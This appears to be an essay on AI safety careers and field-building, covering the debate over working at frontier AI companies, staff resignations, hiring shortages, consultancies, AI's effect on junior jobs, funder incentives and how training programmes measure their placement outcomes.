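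Alexander replied that he had never opposed bargaining, and that if governments won't agree to a pause, he would like the most careful companies to arrange one among themselves. But he objects to asking the better side to give up if bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage of the reply in which he compares this to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

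Pace thinks other comparisons fit better. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because it wants to do so before a worse country does.

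The two sets of comparisons differ over how dangerous the better side is. A Ukrainian victory doesn't risk killing everyone, but a careful company's superintelligence might. If the careful company were ten times less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe, Alexander's comparisons would be reasonable. If it were only slightly less likely, Pace's would fit better, since the company would add another competitor to the race while improving safety very little.

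Nobody has measured this difference. In 2024, 80,000 Hours reported that the website AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the best overall score of any frontier company for avoiding extreme risks, but 80,000 Hours also warned that commercial pressure makes the companies behave more alike. Benton's remark about luck suggests that Benton thought the gap in 2026 was smaller than Anthropic's record implies. The case for protecting a safer company's lead therefore rests on an estimate that outsiders can't check well and that the company's staff have an incentive to misjudge.

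### What departures have achieved

Coxon's post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views by the end of that day, according to Mills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reported a surge of public interest in AI risk over the next few days. They also noted that chief executives of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown, so the resignation was not the only cause. The 115 million views could have come from far fewer people, most of whom may have read only one paragraph.

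It is much harder to say whether the resignation changed any company's policy. These reports appeared within a week, too early to tell. Anthropic did delay a training run at the end of November, but by then it also faced METR's findings, the employees' petition and the non-profits' lawsuit. Evidence that Coxon made a difference would have to come from people who took part in the decision.

Earlier departures from OpenAI had clearer effects. In spring 2024, the company stopped using its restrictive exit agreements after the public learned about them. This made later warnings easier to give, but had no direct effect on how OpenAI built its models. OpenAI also lost an organised safety team through the Superalignment resignations, though it had already left that team short of computing power.

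It is less clear what was lost in the 2026 departures. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he probably took little irreplaceable knowledge with him. Benton's old team lost an experienced researcher, but METR gained one who knows how a frontier company works. Working out the net effect would require knowing who took over Benton's projects, and whether good candidates became less willing to join Anthropic, or more willing because they saw its staff speak freely.

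The departure with the largest known effect was in 2021, when seven people left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Its responsible scaling policy seems to have influenced its rivals, but the company also became one of the strongest competitors in the race that Coxon, Benton and Bengio want to slow down.

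## Which skills AI safety organisations lack

A common reply to the argument for working close to frontier developers is that people who leave a frontier company, or decide not to join one, have plenty of other places to work. On this view, AI safety needs many kinds of people, most of whom never need access to an unreleased model, so newcomers should think more about which skills are scarce and less about how close they can get to the developers.

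There is fairly good evidence that the field needs a broad range of skills, but an organisation can need a skill without having room for everyone who offers it. Many AI safety organisations can't find the staff they need, even though they turn away hundreds of applicants.

### Four studies of hiring

In 2025, Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, these leaders find it hardest to hire great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. (A chief of staff takes over some of an executive's work, such as running a hiring round or drafting public statements.) The summary includes no numbers, so readers can't tell how many leaders named each group. It also doesn't give the questions or say how many people declined to answer.

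MATS Research's 23 interviews from late 2025 go into much more detail, mainly about technical work. One person conducted and analysed all of them, and few were with governance organisations. MATS Research also used them to predict what employers will want in two to five years. A commenter asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, and was told that nobody had formally checked.

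A third study covers 3,654 job adverts from 540 organisations that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each advert has tags for the main skills the job requires. Research appeared in 43% of them, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, operations and information security in 19% each, and management in 14%. Many jobs had more than one tag. The tags record which skills employers ask for, which may differ from the skills they struggle to find. A research job filled in a week counts as much as a chief of staff job that takes a year to fill. The data also omits the many senior jobs that employers fill without advertising.

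The fourth is a spring 2026 review of everything its author could find about hiring in AI safety from the previous three years or so. The author, who also analysed the job postings, had been in the field for only about four months. The author warns that the review may be biased because it draws heavily on MATS Research and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

These four studies therefore aren't independent of one another. 80,000 Hours ran the survey and supplied the job postings, and the review repeats many of MATS Research's findings. Everyone involved also helps people into the field for a living, or hopes to, which gives them some reason to look for shortages.

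### The people employers can't find

Five kinds of people come up repeatedly, though no single study has good evidence on all five.

In interviews, employers told MATS Research that they most lacked senior researchers who could choose promising questions and guide junior colleagues through them. According to the review, research managers, who plan projects and keep researchers on track, are also particularly hard to find. They need to understand the research but don't have to be brilliant at it, so a middling researcher who is good at managing people might contribute more by becoming one.

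AI safety organisations also lack experienced operations leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, found senior management and operations jobs the hardest to fill. The ideal candidate has helped a start-up or non-profit grow from, say, 30 employees to 100, and also knows a lot about AI safety. According to the review, employers mostly have to choose between experience and commitment to the cause. One non-profit planned to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year, and it will struggle to do so without somebody who has managed such growth before.

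The evidence for a shortage of security specialists comes mostly from job postings and a 2023 survey. Both predate Anthropic's Mythos models, and AI that is very good at hacking could increase the need for human specialists or replace some of them.

The fourth group is people who understand both policy and technology. The last is grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation funds. The review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people gave away $300 million, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million. Most of this evidence comes from grantmakers themselves. Career advisers usually describe grantmaking as a job for people with years in the field, but grantmakers disagree about how much experience it takes, and some of them got the job soon after graduate school.

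### What companies want and what other employers want

The postings also show how the skills that companies look for differ from those that other employers want:

| Employer | Postings | Skills that appeared most often |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
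| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The company figures cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. These six placed less than a fifth of all the adverts but nearly half of those that asked for security skills. Only about 12% of other employers' adverts asked for them. Most of the company jobs didn't list research as a main skill, so someone who wants to work close to frontier models doesn't have to be a researcher.

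The table is less informative about what companies want overall, because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. Operations, for example, appeared in only 6.5% of the company postings, but 80,000 Hours advises against most such jobs. The four groups in the table cover fewer than half of the 3,654 postings, because the analyst left out organisations that were hard to classify.

The UK AI Security Institute strongly affects the public-sector figures because it placed 215 of the 386 adverts. It wanted software engineers for a third of its jobs, compared with 12% at other public bodies. A programmer who hopes to work in government safety testing may therefore have only one or two realistic employers, while someone with a policy background has more choice.

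Of the 349 leadership jobs the study analysed separately, 52% were tagged with management, 36% with operations and 34% with policy, but less than 9% with research. This is a reason to doubt the common practice of promoting researchers to run organisations. It isn't conclusive, because the tags record only the main skills for each job, and a head of research still needs to understand the research.

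### How little is known about policy jobs

Policy is the second most common skill in the postings, and outsiders have had some of their clearest successes there, such as the Illinois audit requirement. Yet the review found almost no public information about what policy organisations need. The most thorough account it found dates from 2023, before any of the three state laws passed.

The newer sources seem to disagree about experience, probably because one describes a first policy role and the other a senior one. 80,000 Hours reports that one to three years in policy is plenty to start making a difference. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, describes an ideal policy lead who has worked directly with government and has a strong network there. Nobody has published figures on how many roles are vacant at each level.

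MATS Research's few governance interviews are more specific about what candidates lack. Many technically strong people don't know which government agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress's work differs from the executive branch's. They also need to get along with people who disagree with them and to accept partial victories, as Senator Edly-Allen did in Illinois. Employers said people learn this mostly by working in government rather than by reading about it.

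Some organisations need people with a particular language or citizenship. A Mandarin speaker could follow Chinese AI policy directly, and a European citizen can apply to the EU AI Office. Someone with one of these advantages may be hard to replace even early in their career. But "policy" also covers lobbying, legal research, technical standards and compliance work, and nearly half of the policy postings listed research skills too. A law graduate therefore can't tell from a general claim that the field needs more policy people whether anyone wants to hire them.

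### Why employers turn people away

A shortage of supervision explains much of the mismatch between vacancies and applicants. MATS Research found that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, even if there is money to hire more. So organisations look for people who can set their own direction and do useful work immediately. They can tolerate few hiring mistakes, because an employee who turns out to need a lot of help takes up scarce supervision time. They also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because they learn more about how someone works from these than from a CV.

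More than ten hiring managers told BlueDot much the same, and said they wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot sells nothing to these employers, but it promotes its free course as a first step for applicants, so it may emphasise the gaps a course can fill.

Meanwhile, the supply of juniors is growing fast. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, while the earlier headcounts suggest that only about 1,400 people were working in the whole field. The estimate may count some people twice, since many do a beginners' programme before a more selective one, and not everyone who finishes will want a job straight away. Even if only half did, at least 1,000 people would want one.

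As an invented example, suppose 60 people can each supervise three juniors, making 180 places. If a junior needs two years before working independently, about 90 places open each year, so 1,000 job-seekers would mean about 11 for each place. Training another 500 juniors wouldn't add any places. Each new supervisor would add three, and research managers could add 60 by taking over enough routine work for each of the original supervisors to take a fourth junior.

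The earlier formula's *c* is low for a typical graduate in this example, because someone similar would have filled the place. It is much higher for a supervisor. This is true at both non-profits and frontier companies, so a graduate doesn't become hard to replace just by avoiding the companies.

Nobody knows how many people can supervise or how many juniors each can take on. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so more than 60 people can supervise at least part-time, but three juniors each may be too many. Supervision isn't the only limit on hiring, since some of the larger organisations told MATS Research that they had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules.

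### Whether employers are too cautious

Supervision is a less convincing explanation when the applicants are experienced. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, technology and health care. One organisation received 670 applications for one job, but some jobs stayed vacant for months. Several interviewees said employers would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

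One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another finished weeks of applications and tests, but the final interviewer hadn't seen the earlier work. Experienced applicants also met interviewers who were early in their careers and didn't know how to judge a communications director or a product manager.

Employers also complained that some applicants used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the job advert that they couldn't discuss the listed experience in a phone call. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well.

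Estimates of how many good applicants there are vary. One hiring manager in the interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But in April 2026, two field-building organisations launched a residency for generalists, people whose main skill is running, managing or connecting organisations. They said that adverts for non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the core requirements. Those requirements included competence, commitment to the cause and knowledge of AI safety. A hospital's head of operations might count as a strong candidate by the hiring manager's standard but not meet these requirements.

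The disagreement is partly about how long it takes to learn the field. 80,000 Hours gives good reasons to want people who already know it. Senior operations staff sometimes have to stand in for the leaders, and an organisation that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will make some unusual decisions about money and risk. Busy colleagues also don't have time to teach a newcomer all this. But in another small set of interviews, several people at AI safety organisations said a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks. A commenter doubted this unless the newcomer got a great deal of individual mentoring.

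If experienced outsiders do need only weeks of training, an organisation loses time by searching eight months for someone who needs none. Caution makes more sense if the training takes a year, especially in a team of ten, where one bad manager can do a lot of damage. Employers could find out fairly cheaply by hiring a few outsiders on fixed contracts and recording how long they take to become useful.

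The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of entering the field, so people who had found jobs easily were less likely to take part. Experienced staff are also scarce outside AI safety. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report*, a British survey across many industries, found that 35% of organisations struggled to fill AI jobs and that senior ones were particularly hard to fill.

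### Borrowing engineers from consultancies

Safety organisations can get around slow hiring by paying another company for its engineers. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether IT consultancies had people who could do technical safety research. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered consulting in machine learning. Together, these 403 had about 3.27 million employees.

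Schons and colleagues then used keyword searches and language models to judge employees' LinkedIn profiles, and combined the results in a statistical model. Their central estimate was that 1,121 people, or about one employee in 3,000, had strong research skills in machine learning, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165 people. They detected no one with these skills in nearly a third of the firms.

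In a test on 585 profiles that two people had also rated, the method recognised 79% of those with the right skills and ruled out 93% of those without. Because so few of the 3.27 million people have these skills, a 7% error rate would mean well over 200,000 false alarms, and the estimate depends heavily on how the statistical model corrects for them. The method's median estimate was only nine such researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues call this implausible and explain that they had designed the model for consultancies and lacked detailed profiles for some large firms.

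They also tested some companies directly. They approached 97, more than half of which weren't on the list of consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. The companies had to extend a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge so that it removed the knowledge in stages, then build the extended method into an existing set of tests. Three companies scored above 90% and were recommended, two were recommended conditionally, and three failed. The companies' prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, although two did the trial for free. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $90,000 to $700,000 for each full-time engineer.

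The trial shows that some outside companies can do this work well, but results from eight volunteers don't establish how many of the 403 consultancies could. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the task eight times each and scored only 30–40%. Those models are more than a year old, and newer agents would probably do much better, so a funder deciding today would need to repeat the comparison.

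Even the best consultancies preferred to work with what Schons and colleagues call a "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the project's purpose and direction. Consultancies could therefore save a safety organisation months of recruiting and much of the daily management, but they would still need some attention from the senior researchers the field lacks. They would be most useful to someone with a clear plan and too few engineers to carry it out.

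### How AI tools change the demand for juniors

AI agents also take up supervisors' time. A senior researcher with two spare hours a day can spend them helping a graduate or checking several agents' work. At the median OpenAI researcher's rate of use, a year of agents costs about as much as some organisations pay a researcher. Agents don't need two years of training, but they do need a supervisor who can recognise bad work.

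Experienced staff seem to have more of that skill. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the result and produce tangled code that someone has to rewrite. At the time, employers mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. But most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would value people who invent new lines of research more highly, because AI would do more of the routine experiments.

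Anthropic may already have made this change. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "returns on intuition" had grown. The headline goes further than Clark's words, since a company can hire more senior people and still want some juniors.

Safety non-profits also advertise few jobs for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at all 69 jobs open at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. It classed 6% of them, about four jobs, as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. A similar share of Anthropic's jobs were accessible to beginners. The data cover only one day and a few employers, and most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority. 80,000 Hours is more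 encouraging about jobs outside technical research, for which it says one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship can be enough.

It is hard to say how much of this AI has caused. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mixed evidence from the wider economy. Two national studies found little effect on total employment, but there are signs of harm to junior workers in some jobs. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that start-ups built around AI hire 15% fewer entry-level staff than similar companies. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that adverts for junior and senior jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That looks more like a general slowdown in hiring than AI replacing beginners.

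*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when the tasks were complex. Safety research has plenty of complex tasks, which should protect some junior jobs. But it also has many simple ones, such as running the same test on ten models, and beginners used to learn by doing them.

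If nobody hires beginners, the field will eventually run short of experienced people. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) raises this problem for software engineers in South Korea, where entry-level jobs made up only 4.4% of IT postings, though it warns that AI may not be the main cause. In AI safety, whether it makes sense to train beginners depends partly on forecasts of AI progress. An organisation that expects AI to take over research within two years has little reason to train a graduate, but if that takes ten years instead, the organisation will have trained too few supervisors.

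## How training programmes and funders choose whom to support

Fellowships and the foundations that pay for them have to choose people now, without knowing whether AI will take over research in two years or ten. They also have to decide whether they believe the argument for proximity to frontier companies. A programme director who is persuaded will look for applicants these companies might hire, bring in mentors from them, and treat a job offer from Anthropic as a success. One who isn't may treat the same offer as a waste of a donor's money, since Anthropic could have trained the person itself.

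### Companies or independent organisations

Placing a fellow at a company is cheap for a funder because the company pays the salary. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fellowship costs $100,000 per person and a junior researcher costs a non-profit $250,000 a year. Donors would pay $100,000 for a fellow who goes to OpenAI and $850,000 for one who goes to a non-profit for three years. With $8.5 million, they could train 85 people for the companies, or train ten people and employ them outside the companies for three years. The company fellows would also get access to newer models and learn how a production system works.

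But a company with billions of dollars would probably have filled most of its safety jobs without the donors' help, while the ten non-profit jobs exist only because somebody paid for them. If one in ten of the 85 fellows adds to the number of safety staff the companies would have had anyway, the gain is eight or nine people, slightly fewer than the ten in non-profit jobs. This comparison depends almost entirely on the one-in-ten figure, which nobody has measured.

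Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that people in AI safety drift towards the companies without weighing the choice properly. He distinguishes an inside game, in which people earn the trust of a company's staff and look for compromises, from an outside game, in which they build political support and are willing to be adversarial. Douglas would like the field to play both. But the field has no single strategy, so people follow their incentives, which he thinks mostly favour the inside game. For example, junior safety researchers tend to be cautious about criticising frontier companies.

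Douglas's first piece of evidence is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on the board. Douglas says the grant may have been larger than all spending on technical AI safety at the time. He adds that almost all of the funder's governance grants support the inside game, that it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that its chief executive and another senior figure left for Anthropic.

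The board seat and the moves to Anthropic are well known, although Holden Karnofsky had stopped running the foundation before he joined the company. The claim about governance grants is harder to judge, because a grant to a think tank that advises Congress could count as either kind of influence, depending on the advice.

Douglas also points to Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that has housed Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk team, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, and has many offices for company staff. His understanding, as an outsider to a private decision, is that Constellation once withdrew the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's access for being too adversarial. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Still, sharing an office with company staff doesn't seem to have silenced everyone. The AI Futures Project has publicly called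 for a pause in AI research and development, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, helped investigate OpenAI.

Douglas's evidence about fellowships is more anecdotal. He has the impression that applicants greatly prefer mentors at frontier companies, and he has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a job at one. He has also heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic, even though they felt participants in its fellowship mostly weren't doing safety work. A programme could test some of this by asking new fellows, in confidence, where they hope to work.

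Funders may have good reasons to prefer seeking influence inside institutions to campaigning publicly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that people who enter the field can do harm by alienating potential allies. A clumsy public campaign could alienate many of them. Coefficient Giving's funding also hasn't led all its recipients to the same position. 80,000 Hours, which it funds, still advises against most jobs at AI companies.

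Scott Alexander's essay against unilateral stopping in effect defends placing people at AI companies. If the careful companies may have to make dangerous AI safe without a global pause, a fellowship that sends them capable people is useful. Vitalik Buterin sees this attitude as part of a wider shift in the AI scene around San Francisco, from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. People who expect a few careful companies to make AI safe will naturally want to stay on good terms with them.

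Inside and outside influence may also depend on each other. In a discussion of *The Invisible Side of AI Governance*, its author accepted that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders then used. If so, a funder can't simply count which side produced more agreements, because an official who agrees to an adviser's private request may be responding to a month of angry phone calls.

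### Money from people who own company shares

Douglas expects the pull towards the companies to get stronger as Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation give more money to AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years on the risks of advanced AI. If $20 billion went to AI safety over five years, it could pay for 8,000 people at $500,000 a year each, nearly six times the estimated size of the field. Non-profits could also buy more computing power and offer salaries that someone leaving a frontier company might accept.

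Employees don't always share their employer's interests, as the petition for a slowdown showed. An engineer at Anthropic could donate to a group that criticises Anthropic, and some might particularly want to. Money earned at frontier companies could therefore fund a much larger field outside them, including some of their toughest critics.

But much of this wealth is in shares. Someone with $50 million of Anthropic stock loses $5 million if a new law or a critical report cuts the price by a tenth. They may still want to support the critics, but a non-profit that depends on their gifts has a reason to soften its next report, even if no donor asks it to. The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer connection to a developer, since it controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

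Donations from many employees of one company are also less secure than they seem. A non-profit with 30 donors who work at Anthropic might lose most of its income at once if the company's share price collapsed. It would then have to cut staff for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work.

Company-linked money can also damage an organisation's reputation even when it doesn't change what the organisation does. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI. The attackers called the warnings a paid campaign, partly meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interest in avoiding regulation spread this story, but also reports that it persuaded several politicians. A safety group with large gifts from Anthropic's staff would find the accusation harder to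 answer than one with none.

Donors can reduce these problems by selling their shares before giving, providing several years' funding in advance, or letting someone with no stake in a company choose the recipients. Recipients can publish their donors and limit company-linked money to, say, a quarter of their budget. How strict they need to be depends on their work. A course for operations managers can probably take more of this money than an evaluator that has to judge whether Anthropic's next model is safe.

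### Newcomers or experienced professionals

Supervisors are already scarce, so a programme that trains more beginners may only leave more people waiting for supervision. A rough calculation shows how much the choice between newcomers and experienced professionals depends on time. Suppose an experienced professional needs three months to learn the field and then does one unit of useful work a year, while a newcomer needs two years to learn it. During those two years the newcomer does a fifth of a unit a year, but supervising them takes about as much work from others in the field, so their net contribution is about zero.

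Over two years, the professional produces 1.75 units and the newcomer none. Over ten years, the professional produces 9.75 and the newcomer 8. If the professional costs twice as much, the newcomer is the better investment over ten years. These numbers are invented, but changing them moderately wouldn't improve the newcomer's two-year result much.

The calculation leaves out what the professional would have done otherwise. A hospital manager who moves into AI safety may leave a job that was already protecting people. The calculation also assumes that an employer will hire the professional. According to 80,000 Hours, employers want proof that a senior applicant makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to practise or demonstrate this skill. These professionals also have families and demanding jobs, which leave little time for conferences and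 part-time projects.

Programmes for professionals therefore need a different design from student fellowships. 80,000 Hours thinks professionals often need a way to learn about the field and meet people in a few hours instead of a few weeks. Introductions to employers, followed by a short paid contract, might help a 45-year-old operations director more than three months of seminars. For well-defined jobs, such as running an organisation's IT systems, the director may need little knowledge of AI safety.

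Newcomers have advantages too. They can move to another country or change subject more easily, and some quickly take on a lot of responsibility. MATS itself began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, whom a funder requiring 15 years' experience would have rejected.

### Researchers or generalists

Fellowships train mostly researchers. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 others. Research fellows would make up 87% of the total, yet research was a main skill in only 43% of the job adverts on 80,000 Hours' board. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because an advert can list several skills, but the difference is large.

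The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours. At the same time, it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people. Kairos has a similar problem with its Pathfinder Fellowship, which helps people build university AI safety groups. Most participants so far have gone on to research, even though their experience would suit them to field-building.

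There is still a case for training researchers first. People generally find it easier to move from research or policy into field-building than the reverse, so starting in research leaves more options open. Published research also gives employers something to judge, while good management is hard to see from outside. Even a well-run organisation needs good ideas to improve safety. But a researcher who could become an excellent manager usually has little reason to switch, because research brings more recognition and often better pay.

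80,000 Hours argues that field-building can achieve more than direct work because it multiplies other people's efforts. Someone who helps ten people find useful jobs gets some of the credit for all ten careers. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey included only people who had entered the field, not those put off by a bad course or a discouraging adviser.

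80,000 Hours makes a similar case for helping existing organisations grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their staff roughly five- to tenfold since 2023, and organisations that want to keep up need people who can run a much bigger team. A good chief operating officer can make everyone else more productive. A good recruiter can refer the runner-up for a job to another organisation, which saves that organisation a search and keeps a capable person in the field.

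Both arguments come from an organisation that does field-building itself. The multiplier is also limited by the number of jobs available, so a field-builder who trains 50 people for 20 vacancies can't take credit for 50 careers.

The cheapest change for a fellowship with mostly research applicants may be to offer a few places to generalists. It could choose people who already help run something, such as a student group or a small charity, and pair each of them with a chief of staff instead of a research mentor.

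### Quick placement or slow training

A fellowship can prepare people for a job within months, or help them start a doctorate or spend several years in government. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work) to take off within two years may feel they should be acting rather than writing. According to Transformer, the field has built its own system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish as quickly as companies release new models.

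This speed helps when a paper about a model can go out of date before a journal accepts it. But Transformer also warns that AI safety researchers may be creating new problems by avoiding academia's. Someone who learns only from colleagues with similar beliefs may never meet a statistician who could spot a mistake in their experiment. A doctorate takes years, but it can teach someone to choose a question and defend an answer to people who disagree. Employers say they lack people with these skills.

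Frazier and Chandar warn that universities also need some of these people to stay. A fellowship that persuades a doctoral student to drop out may fill a vacancy this year but deprive the field of a teacher for the next 30 years.

People can sometimes combine graduate study with safety research. One MATS graduate, when surveyed, was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research that began in the fellowship. A programme that counts only full-time safety jobs six months later might record this person as a failure, although they could be one of its best investments if AI progress takes a decade.

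### Where the trainees go

MATS reports that 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Such figures depend on who answers. An older survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), reported that 78% of respondents from the first four programmes were working on alignment or control, but only 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, had replied.

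That implies roughly 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they did this work. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with a good job to report may be more willing to reply.

The 78% also includes people in very different positions. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher may have a generous grant and excellent ideas, or may be living on savings while looking for a job.

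The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* identified only three alumni who said they had gone into work that makes AI more capable, two of whom replied too late for the main statistics. This is mildly reassuring for people who worry that safety fellowships mostly supply AI companies' capabilities teams, but the survey is from 2024, when far fewer people had completed a fellowship.

A later analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, found that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked at an AI safety non-profit or for-profit. It warns that engaged alumni were much more likely to reply. Because the range combines non-profits and for-profits, a funder can't use it to work out how many people ended up working close to frontier models. To show this, a programme would have to report separate figures for frontier companies, government bodies, independent evaluators and other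 non-profits.

Policy fellowships are hard to compare with MATS. The Horizon fellowship pays people to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, so nearly all its fellows have a policy job from the start. A more useful measure is how many still work in government a few years after their funding ends. Chris Clay, who compiled outcomes from several technical and governance programmes, also estimated that about 80% of participants stay in the field, but gave several reasons not to rely on that figure.

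BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. That is about one in seven, a respectable share given that many people take the course out of curiosity. It would also be some 70% of the whole field, which the earlier headcounts suggest has about 1,400 people. That figure is probably so high in large part because BlueDot counts many jobs that the headcounts missed.

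### What a placement rate leaves out

A placement rate shows what happened to the people a programme chose, but not how much of that was due to the programme. Very selective programmes can have excellent placement rates because they choose people who would have succeeded anyway.

A donor who looks only at placement rates may choose the programme that adds fewer people to the field. Suppose two programmes have 100 fellows each. The first places 90 in safety jobs, but 80 of them would have found such jobs without it, so it adds 10 people to the field. The second places 50, of whom 10 would have found such jobs anyway, so it adds 40.

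80,000 Hours makes a similar correction for BlueDot. It supposes, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field. It concludes that BlueDot would still be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That would be about 14 careers for each of BlueDot's seven staff.

An extra 100 people may add less than 100 careers' worth of work. If 70 of them took jobs that equally good applicants would have filled, the gain is closer to 30 careers. That would still be more than four for each member of BlueDot's staff, so field-building can look good even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

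When asked what they gained from the fellowship, MATS alumni mentioned research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another, unless it helps the employer recognise a good candidate it would have missed.

The best way to find out whether a programme leads more people to work on AI safety would be a lottery. The programme could admit its strongest applicants as usual, draw lots among those just below them, and check two years later what the winners and losers were doing. It would need about 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share working on AI safety. A fellowship could reach that number over four rounds with ten lottery places each. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would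 take about 350 people in each group, which is more than most single programmes could manage, though several could pool their results.

Applicants who missed out would have to agree to take part in the follow-up. Some would get into another fellowship in the meantime, so the test would measure the value of one particular programme, not of training in general. Its results would also apply only to borderline applicants, but they are the ones who would get an extra place.

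A lottery still wouldn't show whether a graduate had displaced someone else. To find out, the programme could ask employers who their second choice was, how much worse they expected that person to be, and whether they would otherwise have left the job empty. It could also ask fellows to write down their plans before the programme starts, because grateful fellows may later exaggerate how much they needed it. In September 2026, MATS advertised for an *Impact Analyst* to start by 1 December. The analyst could start with employers' answers, long before a lottery produced results.

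### How a programme might divide 100 places

The table below is an illustration for a programme that can train 100 people. The first two columns assume AI takes over most research within about two years, and the third assumes this takes ten years or more.

| Who gets a place | Two years, accepts proximity | Two years, doubts proximity | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people going to frontier companies | 45 | 10 | 10 |
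| Experienced people going to evaluators and government bodies | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Experienced managers and operations staff for other independent organisations | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Experienced people working on law, policy and public communication | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Newcomers to research | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Newcomers to operations and field-building | 5 | 5 | 15 |

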